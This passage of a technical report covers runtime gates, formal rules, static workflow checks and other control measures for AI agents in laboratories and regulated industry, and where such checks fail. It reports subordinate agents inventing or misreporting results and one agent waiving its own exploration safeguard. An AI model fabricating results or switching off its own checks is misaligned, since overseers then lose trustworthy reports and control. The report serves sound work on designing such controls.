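The same division works for computation, where the limits protect the evidence as well as the budget. The entries below are illustrations.

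| Kind of work | Fixed before the run | Free during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Spending limit, permitted data, test data the agent may not see, what the log must contain | Choice and order of simulations, model settings, candidates to drop |
| Physical experiment | Temperature and pressure limits, permitted reagents and quantities, steps that need approval | The next experiment and its conditions within the limits |
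| Drug manufacture | Approved procedure, validated software, product specification, who signs | Very little in production, more in early development |

Limits that protect the test data matter because an agent that can see those data may tune its method to them without breaking any physical rule. Similarly, a study that tests for an effect needs a statistical stopping rule set before it starts, because otherwise the agent can keep collecting data until the result looks good.

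### Rules for regulated laboratories

21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. It dates from 1997 and doesn't mention AI. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operator entries and actions that create, change or delete records. A change may not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Each electronic signature must belong to one person and show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as approval.

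In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and use discretion in enforcing several requirements, including those on audit trails. Companies still had to keep the records that other FDA rules require.

Part 11 doesn't fit agents well. Suppose an agent reprocesses a measurement and the measured impurity falls from 0.12% to 0.09%, under the limit of 0.10%. If the agent has its own account, as CISA and its partners advise for OT, the audit trail records the agent and the old value, but Part 11 doesn't require a reason for the change. The agent also can't sign for the result, because a signature has to belong to a person.

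The EU's counterpart for computerised systems in drug manufacture is Annex 11 of its GMP guidelines. Under the current version, companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, building in an audit trail of GMP-relevant changes and deletions. They should also document the reason for each such change and review the trail regularly. That would expose the missing explanation in the impurity example, though an explanation written by the agent might not be the true one. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, Annex 11 was last substantively updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, now closed, covered a revision of Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI.

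The draft of Annex 22 from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, covers only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. It says that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft* explains that companies could still use them if the output doesn't influence decisions affecting safety, quality or data integrity, and a qualified person is responsible for evaluating it. Under such a rule, an agent could help draft training material but couldn't decide whether a batch fails because of an impurity.

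The case for requiring identical outputs is that each test is then more informative. If a fixed model classifies a sample correctly today, it will classify the same data correctly tomorrow. A language model that gets an input wrong 2% of the time will still pass a single test on it 98% of the time. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, adds that the draft requires proof that test data are independent of training data, which is hard to provide when nobody outside the supplier knows what the model was trained on.

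But a model can also be consistently wrong, and a language model's proposal may be harmless if a fixed calculation and a qualified person both check it before it takes effect. Industry has asked for a rule that depends on the risk of each use. The ban is still a proposal and may change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 public comments on the annex. In February, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but after its June meeting on data policy it gave early 2027 instead. Ahead of a workshop that began on 30 June, EMA said that responses to the 2025 consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative models and that it was still considering the implications.

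### Why a correct procedure can give a bad finding

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do research when nobody tells them what to measure. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agent got six days for each question, $3,000 for calls to the language model, and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

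The agents did the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing failing machines and running hundreds of experiments, although the researchers had to patch one bug in the software that ran the agents. The work was careful by the standards of repeating and tracing results. The agents wrote a script that reproduces every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final work. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported results, and the orchestrator caught each one.

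Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dismissed them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. In the table study, the agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and spent the remaining days defending the claim that no good detector of this kind exists. Six failures can't establish that claim, and a script that reproduces them exactly doesn't help, because the error is in the conclusion drawn from them.

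A small calculation shows how little a weak test can settle. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true. A test detects a true effect only 30% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.42.$$

If an idea has a 0.5 chance of being true, a negative result from a test that rarely detects true effects hardly changes that chance. If the test detected true effects 90% of the time, the same result would lower the chance to about 0.10. Only the stronger test justifies dropping the idea, even though both can run without a fault and leave a complete log.

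More review didn't fix the papers. The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that human experts later named. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also left more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

The researchers told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let a subordinate agent waive this safeguard by rating the exploration as sufficient. In the persona study, exploration ended after five hours. Enforcing the rule outside the agent would have kept it exploring for longer, though it couldn't have made the agent choose better experiments.

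The study is limited to two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative claims. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, they repeated the table study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. That agent registered its hypotheses in advance and found a dataset with real changes, but it spent most of its money on trying ideas and had too little left to test one properly.

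## Turning written rules into rules a machine can check

Laboratories and utilities write most of their rules for people. A chemist told never to mix an acid with bleach understands that rinsing the acid's beaker with bleach would break the rule. A runtime gate lacks that background knowledge, so someone has to reduce each rule to a yes-or-no test on data the gate receives.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written rules for laboratory robots into rules a machine can check. One example is a rule for hydrochloric acid, "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Mixing the acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, releases toxic chlorine gas.

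### From a sentence to a monitor

A language model first fills in a form with six fields. For this rule, the form looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions in scope | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
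| Response | Block the action |

Ordinary software then compiles the form into a monitor, a small program that runs when the robot's controller proposes an action. The compiler uses the type of constraint to choose one of several ready-made checks and the scope to determine which actions trigger it. It links the substances to entries in a registry that lists which chemicals must not come into contact. If the compiler can't match the form to the registry or to a check, it rejects the form. No language model is used once the robot is running.

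The monitor needs the arguments of the proposed action, such as the source and destination, and a record of what each container holds. Let $S$ be the contents of the source and $D$ the contents of the destination. The monitor blocks action $a$ if

$$a \in \{\text{pour, transfer, mix}\} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{some } x \in S \text{ and } y \in D \text{ are incompatible}.$$

Suppose the robot proposes to transfer 20 ml of acid to beaker 7, and the record lists bleach there. Both parts of the test are true, so the robot doesn't pour. If beaker 7 is empty, the transfer goes ahead and the software adds the acid to the record for the next check.

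The form has no field for exceptions. A laboratory might allow acid in a beaker that once held bleach if the robot has since emptied and rinsed it. Someone then has to write that exception into the condition and make sure the record includes the rinsing. Trying the rule on permitted and forbidden cases before the robot runs exposes gaps like this. The cases below are illustrations, and the last column applies the test above literally.

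| Proposed action | Correct verdict | Verdict of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pour acid into an empty beaker | Pass | Pass |
| Pour acid into a beaker of bleach | Block | Block |
| Pour bleach into a beaker of acid | Block | Block |
| Pour acid into a rinsed beaker whose record still lists bleach | Pass | Block |
| Pour acid into a waste bottle with no recorded contents | Block | Pass |
| Rinse a beaker of acid with bleach | Block | Pass, because "rinse" is not in scope |

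The last two mistakes could release chlorine. LabGuard's lookup treats two substances as compatible unless the registry lists them as incompatible, so it doesn't block an action when a record is blank. When the hazard is a toxic gas, blocking the action is safer if the contents are unknown. Checking the permitted cases matters too, because a rule that blocks everything would still get every forbidden case right.

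### How accurate the translation is

Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in the chemical database PubChem, 50 from experts writing for robots and 20 from chemical safety references. Paraphrasing expanded the set to 812 examples, and five annotators reviewed each one. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on the examples and added fixed rules for recognising substances. They then tested it on rules from sources not used in training.

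The system was fairly good at identifying the actions a rule covers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct actions it found with the share of its answers that were correct, was 79.4 out of 100. It was much worse at writing the condition, which exactly matched the annotators' version in only 23.1% of cases. A looser comparison gave 36.7%, though it can still miss equivalent conditions, such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp". When the researchers held back only the nine rules about hydrochloric acid, F1 rose to 91.8 and exact condition matches rose to 57.2%.

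In simulated laboratory tasks with monitors compiled from these translations, 23.8% of episodes still contained an unsafe event. The paper's headline comparison is with the 39.5% rate for monitors compiled from the untrained model's translations, so it measures the benefit of better translation rather than the benefit of having monitors at all.

Another test used 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Monitors built from the system's translations caught 41 of the 70. Monitors built from the annotators' labels caught 54 and raised false alarms in four of the 30 safe scenarios. The 16 unsafe scenarios they missed needed checks that LabGuard doesn't have, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat, so even monitors built from a perfect translation would have missed the main danger in the overnight synthesis. All the tests were simulations, and Yang and colleagues make no claim about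 safety in a real laboratory.

### Rules about order

The monitor can apply the bleach rule by looking at a single step. Other rules depend on earlier or later steps, and temporal logic has a compact notation for them. In the table, $G$ means "at every step", $F$ means "now or at some later step", and $O$ means "now or at some earlier step". $p\ W\ q$ means that $p$ holds until $q$ happens, or forever if $q$ never happens.

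| Form | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The heater is never on ($h$) while the airflow is low ($l$) | $G\,\neg(h \wedge l)$ |
| Always before | Every release ($r$) has an earlier approval ($a$) | $G(r \rightarrow O\,a)$ |
| Within $k$ steps | After an airflow alarm ($m$), the heater is off within three steps | $G(m \rightarrow F_{\le 3}\,\neg h)$ |
| Until | The stirrer runs ($s$) until the reactor is cool ($c$) | $s\ W\ c$ |

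"Within three steps" counts recorded events, which may be an hour apart. Checking a 30-second deadline requires timestamps and a timer that keeps running when no event arrives.

Small differences in wording can reverse the order that a rule requires. "Approval eventually follows release" becomes $G(r \rightarrow F\,a)$, while "no release until approval" becomes $\neg r\ W\ a$. The two formulas give different results for the same runs:

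| What happens in the run | Approval eventually follows release | No release until approval |
|---|---|---|
| Release, then approval | Satisfied | Violated |
| Approval, then release, then the run ends | Violated | Satisfied |
| Neither | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The first formula permits the dangerous order and rejects the safe one. It can suit a reversible change that a supervisor reviews the next morning, but not an irreversible step, such as adding the toxic reagent or exposing customers' appliances to excess voltage, because by the time a person refuses, the step has already happened. An irreversible step needs the second formula, which a gate can enforce by blocking the release. The usual "until" of temporal logic, written $U$, would be slightly wrong here because it also requires the approval to come eventually. If an operator refused a release, the run would violate the formula even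 though nothing had gone wrong.

The second formula still has a gap, because one approval at 9 a.m. would permit every later release. Each release has to match its own approval. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write such a match in a rule language called Agent-C. In its example, a shop's agent may read an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and that customer must own the order. The rule therefore connects an argument of the later call to the output of the earlier one and to the shop's database. In the feeder example, the release command would have to contain the same plant, cap and expiry time as the approval.

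On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks. A system that blocks every call breaking its formal rules should score 100% against those rules, so the result is little evidence that the rules match what the business intended.

Another approach is to specify the permitted sequences of tool calls. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. A call goes ahead only if it and the calls before it match all or the start of a permitted sequence. The researchers point out that this prevents forbidden calls (safety) but does not ensure that the agent makes progress (liveness), because an agent that stops working makes no forbidden call.

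### When the checker has to run

A correct rule has no effect if nothing evaluates it at the right moment. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, work out when a checker has to run in order to keep an agent to a prescribed procedure. A run is valid so far if the agent can still complete it in a permitted way. A first deviation is the action that makes this impossible. Let $D$ be the set of all first deviations that can occur, and $C$ the set of those that the checker examines before they take effect. If the checker makes no mistakes and the agent can't override it, every run stays valid exactly when

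$$C = D.$$

A checker keeps every run within the procedure if and only if it examines every possible first deviation, because it refuses each deviation it examines, and any it misses can take effect. A checker called only at certain actions, such as those that change a database, is therefore sufficient only if every possible first deviation occurs at one of those actions.

Suppose the procedure for the overnight synthesis requires the robot to take a control sample before heating, but the gate runs only when the dispenser adds the toxic reagent. If the agent starts the heater without taking the sample, the gate may detect the omission later and block the reagent, but by then it is too late to sample the unheated mixture. To enforce the whole procedure, the gate also has to check the heater command. A gate at the dispenser is enough for a narrower rule, such as requiring sufficient airflow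 when the robot adds the reagent.

PolicyGuide turns a written policy into a workflow graph. A second language model tracks the agent's position in the graph and identifies the next missing step. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, checks only the actions that change records. Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with GPT 5.4 on simulated customer-service tasks, 50 for an airline and 114 each for a shop and a telecoms company. They ran each task four times and counted it as a success only if all four runs succeeded.

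| Domain | Share of policy requirements that fix an order of steps | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 54.0% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The differences in retail and the airline difference between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard are too small to distinguish from chance. In telecoms, where fixing a phone means diagnosing, instructing and checking in order, following the whole workflow tripled the success rate. Giving the agent the graph without the second model helped much less, with a success rate of 32.5% on a subset of 40 telecoms tasks, against 67.5% for the full system.

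These scores mainly depend on how each task ended. For the same 40 tasks, Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent had followed every required step in order. With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right outcome in 142 of 160 runs but followed the full procedure in only 90 (56.2%), so a check of outcomes alone would have passed 52 runs that broke the procedure. The agent followed the full procedure in 17.5% of runs with no guard and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

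PolicyGuide doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its checker is a language model that can be wrong, and it usually runs only after the customer sends a message. Its gate blocks the first unauthorised change but then stays open until the next message. When the researchers forced an immediate retry at 13 saved points, all 13 retries went through. A gate protecting a heater or an export cap would have to block every retry too. The percentages come from customer service, so they can't predict performance in laboratories or utilities. The theorem still applies there because it doesn't depend on the kind of work.

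### How formal rules go wrong

Language models still mistranslate rules. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 software requirements to six language models, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The most common error, in 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the requirement was broken.

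One short requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models got it right only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but said nothing about the other cases, so an override under a forbidden condition broke no rule. The same mistake could affect the rule "the robot may open the hood except while the reagent is unsealed". The correct formula starts from the action:

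$$G(\text{hood opens} \rightarrow \text{reagent sealed}).$$

The formula "if the reagent is sealed, the robot may open the hood" would not forbid anything. Repeating the request was a poor way to correct errors, because four of the six models got the override rule wrong all five times.

"Unless" causes similar trouble. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a language model that treated the word as a plain negation when it meant "until a condition occurs". Suppose the rule is "curtail the plant unless the operator releases it", and the operator releases it at noon. The release ends the curtailment if "unless" means "until", but under a plain negation the curtailment resumes at 12:01 because the operator isn't issuing a release at that moment.

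Some written rules are ambiguous. "During operations" may or may not include cleaning, and if a translator simply picks one reading, the chemist who should decide may not learn that there was a choice. Tiffany and colleagues warn that a vague request to their system produces a broad policy that might permit harmful calls. They also note that some properties are hard to specify exactly, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For a laboratory rule like "stop if the mixture looks wrong", the rule's owner can either replace "looks wrong" with something measurable, such as a colour reading, or leave the decision to a person.

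Missing rules are harder to find because they produce no failed test cases. A list of permitted reagents and quantities gives some protection, since it blocks anything not listed.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule forbids the robot to move while the airflow is low, and another requires it to seal the reagent within 30 seconds of an airflow alarm. If the hood fails while the bottle is open, the robot can't obey both. A gate that blocks every forbidden movement would leave the bottle open. The laboratory has to decide in advance that sealing takes priority. Tools such as FRET can search for some of these conflicts. As Newcomb and Ochoa describe, FRET takes requirements in restricted English and analyses whether any system could satisfy them.

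Other rules refer to quantities that no sensor measures. LabGuard's bleach rule relies on a record of what each container should hold, so it fails if someone tops up a beaker by hand. A record can also be wrong if a transfer fails. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory in Toronto where software confirms that a sample exists in the database before an instrument measures it. Two of the 28 samples still gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers.

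A person's declaration can sometimes replace a sensor. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes another self-driving laboratory, where the software does not start a set of experiments until a technician declares the robot's setup complete. The declaration is only as reliable as the technician's inspection, and it needs an expiry time because the bench can change afterwards.

### Approving and changing the formal version

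Having an expert read and sign the formula is unreliable because people are bad at judging what a formula guarantees. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would guarantee that a team of simulated robots won a game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. They tended to judge rules valid, so they did well on valid rules and badly on rules that let the team lose. Showing the rules as indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) also found misconceptions about temporal logic in surveys of researchers and learners.

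A better method is for the person responsible for the hazard to approve a set of cases and their verdicts, as in the table of beakers. In the laboratory this would be the chemist or safety officer, and at the utility it would be the engineer responsible for voltage. A second person, who knows the notation, then checks that the formula gives those verdicts and adds cases where plausible readings of the rule lead to different verdicts, such as a release followed by an approval. A language model can draft the formula, but the person responsible for the hazard should write the forbidden cases. If the same model writes both, it may misread the rule the same way twice, and the incorrect formula will pass the check.

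Tiffany and colleagues' system instead generates a new policy for each request. They argue that it gives strong protection without people having to write or audit the policies. This makes sense for an office assistant, whose limits depend mostly on what its user wants. But a laboratory's limits depend on the chemistry, so the request for a compound shouldn't determine them.

Approving a rule is of little use if someone can later change it without approval. In the Toronto laboratory, the agent drafted limits for a set of measurements, a researcher approved them, and software enforced them. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections into the instrument to 30. The interface had no way to amend approved limits, so the change went straight into the stored record without going through the approval process. It did no harm,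 since the agent used exactly 20 injections. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge this bypass as a limitation of their design, because the same route could change any limit.

People will need to amend rules during a run, so the system should include a procedure for doing so. Each new version should record who asked for it, who approved it and why. The approver should see the results of all the earlier cases, plus at least one new case that the change affects. The gate should load only approved versions. The responsible person can tighten a limit at once, but a looser limit should take effect only after someone has approved it.

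## Checking a workflow before it runs

A runtime gate can stop a forbidden action when the agent proposes it. If the workflow graph exists in advance, software can often find the mistake earlier by searching the graph for routes that break a rule. This kind of analysis, done before the workflow runs, is called a static check. It examines every branch of the graph, including branches that test runs may never take. If one run in a hundred takes a faulty branch, 100 test runs have a 37% chance of missing it ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

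### Agentproof's graph and its six checks

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a tool that reads workflows written in four common agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). It converts each one into the same kind of graph:

$$G = (V, E, \kappa_V, \kappa_E, T, v_0, V_f).$$

Here $V$ is the set of steps and $E$ the set of permitted transitions. The function $\kappa_V$ gives each step a kind, such as language model, tool, human or router (a step that chooses between branches), and $\kappa_E$ marks each transition as direct, conditional, parallel or part of a loop. $T$ lists the tools each tool step can call, $v_0$ is the start and $V_f$ is the set of exits. The graph contains no model output, so it shows which paths a run can take but not what the model will write.

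Agentproof makes six checks on this graph. The faults in the last column are illustrations from the overnight synthesis.

| Check | What has to hold | A fault it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | Some path leads from the start to every exit | No edge leads to the "synthesis aborted" exit |
| Reverse reachability | Some path leads from every reachable step to an exit | Two agents pass a draft back and forth with no way out |
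| Dead ends | Every step except an exit has a next step | Nothing follows the step that seals the reagent |
| Router shape | Every edge that leaves a router has a condition | The stock check has an unconditional edge to the dispenser |
| Human presence | The graph contains at least one human step | Nobody approves anything |
| Tool declaration | Every tool step names its tools | The dispensing step has an empty tool list |

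If a workflow passes the reverse reachability check, a run can always reach an exit, but it may never do so because it could stay in a loop forever.

When a check fails, the tool usually prints a witness path, a concrete route through the graph that shows the fault. In one of the paper's examples, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails and forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The witness path runs from the start through the router to the draft, where every ordinary email would silently stop.

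The human presence check is weak, since a single human step anywhere in the graph satisfies it. An optional version, human-gate coverage, is more useful for dangerous equipment. The user names the sensitive tools. The checker then deletes every human step from a copy of the graph and searches from the workflow's start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path to that tool has no human step.

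### A path to the dispenser that nobody approves

A simplified graph of the overnight synthesis has eight steps. The on-call technician gives the approval remotely.

| Step | Kind | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Entry | Plan |
| Plan | Language model | Stock check |
| Stock check | Router | Approve if the reagent is in stock, Substitute if it isn't |
| Substitute | Language model | Dispense |
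| Approve | Human | Dispense if the technician agrees, End if not |
| Dispense | Tool | Heat |
| Heat | Tool | End |
| End | Exit | None |

This graph passes all six checks. It has a human step, every step leads to the exit and both edges from the router have conditions. For the coverage check, delete Approve and follow the remaining edges from the start. The search reaches the dispenser by this path:

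$$\text{Start} \to \text{Plan} \to \text{Stock check} \to \text{Substitute} \to \text{Dispense}.$$

If the reagent runs out at night, the language model picks a replacement and the robot adds it without human approval. A test run with the reagent in stock would never reach this branch.

Making Substitute lead to Approve instead of Dispense fixes the workflow. With Approve deleted, a new search reaches Start, Plan, Stock check and Substitute, then stops because every path onward goes through Approve. The search can't reach Dispense, so the check passes. Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search can't reach a tool when the human steps are deleted, every path to that tool in the full graph includes a human step.

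Passing the check doesn't show that the technician agreed. If a developer swapped the two edges that leave Approve, a refusal would lead to the dispenser, and the check would still pass because the path includes a human step. A developer could close this gap by giving the answer "yes" its own step in the graph and requiring every path to the dispenser to include that step. Even then, no analysis of the graph can show whether the technician read the request before answering.

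### Adding the rule's memory to the search

The coverage check applies only to the first use of the dispenser. To require a separate approval for each use, the checker must track earlier events in the run. It does this with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur. For this rule, the states are "no unused approval" (N), "unused approval" (A) and "violation". An approval moves the automaton from N to A, and dispensing moves it from A back to N. Dispensing in state N moves it to "violation".

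The search then covers pairs $(v, q)$, where $v$ is a step of the workflow and $q$ is the automaton's state when the run reaches that step. Suppose the chemist adds an edge from Heat back to Dispense in the repaired graph, so that the robot can add a second portion if the reaction is incomplete.

| Pair | Effect of the step | Next pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (Start, N) | None | (Plan, N) |
| (Plan, N) | None | (Stock check, N) |
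| (Stock check, N) | None | (Approve, N), (Substitute, N) |
| (Substitute, N) | None | (Approve, N) |
| (Approve, N) | Gives an approval or refuses | (Dispense, A) or (End, N) |
| (Dispense, A) | Uses up the approval | (Heat, N) |
| (Heat, N) | None | (End, N), (Dispense, N) |
| (Dispense, N) | Dispenses without an approval | Violation |

Dispense appears twice, because it is allowed with an unused approval and forbidden without one. The witness path is

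$$\text{Start} \to \text{Plan} \to \text{Stock check} \to \text{Approve} \to \text{Dispense} \to \text{Heat} \to \text{Dispense}.$$

The coverage check would have passed this graph. Routing the new edge from Heat to Approve repairs it, because the technician then decides on the second portion too. The pair (Heat, N) now leads to (Approve, N), which the search has already examined, and the search ends without finding a violation.

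The loop allows infinitely many runs, but there are at most $|V| \times |Q|$ pairs, where $Q$ is the set of automaton states. Here that is $8 \times 3 = 24$, so the search always finishes. If it finds no violation, no run that follows the graph can break the rule. A violation it finds may be a false alarm, because the search treats every branch as possible, even those no real run would take.

### Can Agentproof express "no release until approval"?

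Agentproof's users write rules in a small language with seven forms, defined by a grammar in the paper's appendix. The language can't directly express the rule "no release until approval". In temporal logic, that rule is $\neg r\ W\ a$, where $r$ is release and $a$ is approval, so it needs a negated event to the left of the "until". Agentproof's "until" accepts only plain events, its only form with a negation says that an event never happens, and its rules can't refer to the past.

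One of the paper's sample rules, labelled "Deploy approval", puts the two events in the dangerous order:

$$\text{deploy} \rightarrow F\ \text{approve}.$$

In Agentproof, $F$ doesn't have its usual meaning of "eventually". The automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before any approval, so a run that deploys once and never gets an approval passes.

One way to enforce the right order is to attach a tag such as "not_release" to every event except a release and write "not_release until approve". Agentproof's automaton for "until" doesn't require approval ever to occur, so this rule is equivalent to $\neg r\ W\ a$. It works for monitoring a live run, but the static search derives its events from step types and tool names, so it would need an extension to read the tag.

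The other way is to combine two of Agentproof's existing checks. Human-gate coverage requires a human step before the first dispensing. The rule "dispense → F approve", which has an unusual meaning in Agentproof, requires an approval between any two dispensings. If the human step is the approval, each dispensing has its own approval before it.

### How Agentproof performed

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written, each with 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no path reached, one had a badly formed router, and one had a tool step without tools. The tool also flagged ten workflows for having no human step, though the researchers consider some of these alarms arguable or false because the work carried little risk.

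They also wrote 15 rules and compared the static search with ten random runs of each workflow. The search found the violations of forbidden-tool and response rules that the random runs had exposed. It also found a path with a missing review, which the random runs had happened not to take. On artificial graphs, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds for 5,000 steps, not including the search over pairs of steps and rule states.

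These results don't show how common such defects are in real workflows, because the authors deliberately put known mistakes into the set. The counts of five and ten mainly reflect how many they included. The authors acknowledge this, but they still claim a finding about "real-world agent workflow patterns" in their conclusion.

All 15 rules fitted the language, but this is also weak evidence that it is expressive enough, because its designers wrote the rules to use all seven forms. The deployment rule seems to fit only because it requires the approval to come after the deployment.

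### Several agents at once

The search over pairs follows one run through one graph. When several agents work at the same time, a checker has to consider every combination of their positions. Seven agents with ten steps each can be in $10^7$ combinations, and messages in transit add more.

Allegrini and colleagues define terms for stating requirements on such systems. Their model of an orchestrator has four main parts. A core determines what the user wants, a registry lists the available agents and tools, the orchestrating component divides the job into an acyclic graph of subtasks, and a communication layer sends the subtasks out. A second model describes the states of a single subtask. The subtask starts as created, may wait for other subtasks, and then becomes ready, dispatched and in progress. It ends as completed, cancelled or in permanent error, sometimes after retries or a switch to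 a fallback agent.

One of their safety properties concerns the order of subtasks. With $AG$ meaning "at every point of every possible run", it is

$$AG\big(\text{invoke}(t) \rightarrow \text{every subtask that } t \text{ depends on is complete}\big).$$

In the laboratory, the robot's agent may not start dispensing before the hood's agent has finished its airflow check. A matching liveness property says that no subtask waits for ever. With $AF$ meaning "eventually, in every possible continuation", it is

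$$AG\big(\text{waiting}(t) \rightarrow AF\ \neg\,\text{waiting}(t)\big).$$

A deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever, satisfies the first property but violates the second. Suppose the robot's agent won't release its procedure until the hood's agent confirms the airflow, and the hood's agent won't confirm the airflow until it has seen the procedure. Then neither can act. This circular wait forms when agents delegate work to each other outside the orchestrator's graph, which has no cycles.

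Permanent errors can cause the same problem. If the airflow check ends in error at 2 a.m., the dispensing subtask waits for something that will never happen, and the liveness property holds only if some component cancels the subtask.

Allegrini and colleagues specify these properties but don't report proving them for any system or running a model checker (a program that explores every reachable state of a model). They assume the module that vets outside agents works correctly, and they leave deriving models from real code to future work.

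*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model checker to test coordination protocols that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for 48 tasks, including some in drug research. The checker explored every order in which the agents could act, with limits on the number of waiting messages. When it found a fault, it returned the sequence of events that led there, and Claude used this to repair the protocol. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Each final check took less than a minute, even with 7.7 million states.

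Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In six cases, a coordinating agent stopped after the expected number of messages, but a failed tool call had made another agent send one more. In the synthesis, this could leave the robot's agent waiting for a reply beside an open bottle of reagent.

Across 15 tasks in simulation, checking the protocol beforehand reduced the share of runs in which agents got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%. Agents could still get stuck because they received the checked protocol as part of their prompts and could deviate from it. The runtime monitor restricted them to the permitted channels and locks but didn't enforce the order of their steps.

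In a wider comparison using GPT-5 mini, a stricter design, in which a mediator handled all coordination for the agents, reduced stuck runs to 4.5%, compared with 8.8% with the monitor. But only 44.7% of runs with the mediator met every objective, compared with 81.5% with the monitor, because the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

Xia and colleagues don't check liveness, because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times. They also acknowledge that when the checker ran out of time on hard tasks, some repairs simplified the retries in the model. The guarantee then covers only the simplified protocol, which may leave out behaviour the task needs.

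### Contracts between steps

A path can visit the right steps in the right order and still pass on the wrong thing. Morris and colleagues address this in GraphFlow with contracts. Each step states what it requires before it starts and what it ensures when it finishes. For every edge from step $u$ to step $v$, the compiler has to prove that

$$\text{Ensures}_u(\sigma) \Rightarrow \text{Requires}_v(\sigma)$$

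for every state $\sigma$ of the workflow's data. If Dispense requires a recorded airflow of at least 0.4 metres per second, a preceding step that ensures at least 0.5 is acceptable. A step that ensures only that the hood is switched on isn't, and the compiler rejects the connection.

GraphFlow offers these proofs only for diagrams without loops or parallel branches, so the synthesis, with its possible second portion, would not qualify. The proofs also rely on assumptions about the results of outside systems, people and AI models. The airflow reading comes from a sensor, so a proof would show that the contracts fit together but not that air is moving through the hood.

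No tested version of the verified part exists yet. Morris and colleagues have specified the semantics and are still developing the proof checking. Their pilot at three clinics used an earlier prototype without contracts. It completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs, where a run counted as complete once the first order had gone into the health-record system. The pilot is evidence that clinics can run workflows from diagrams, but it did not test the benefit of proofs.

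### When a branch depends on the model

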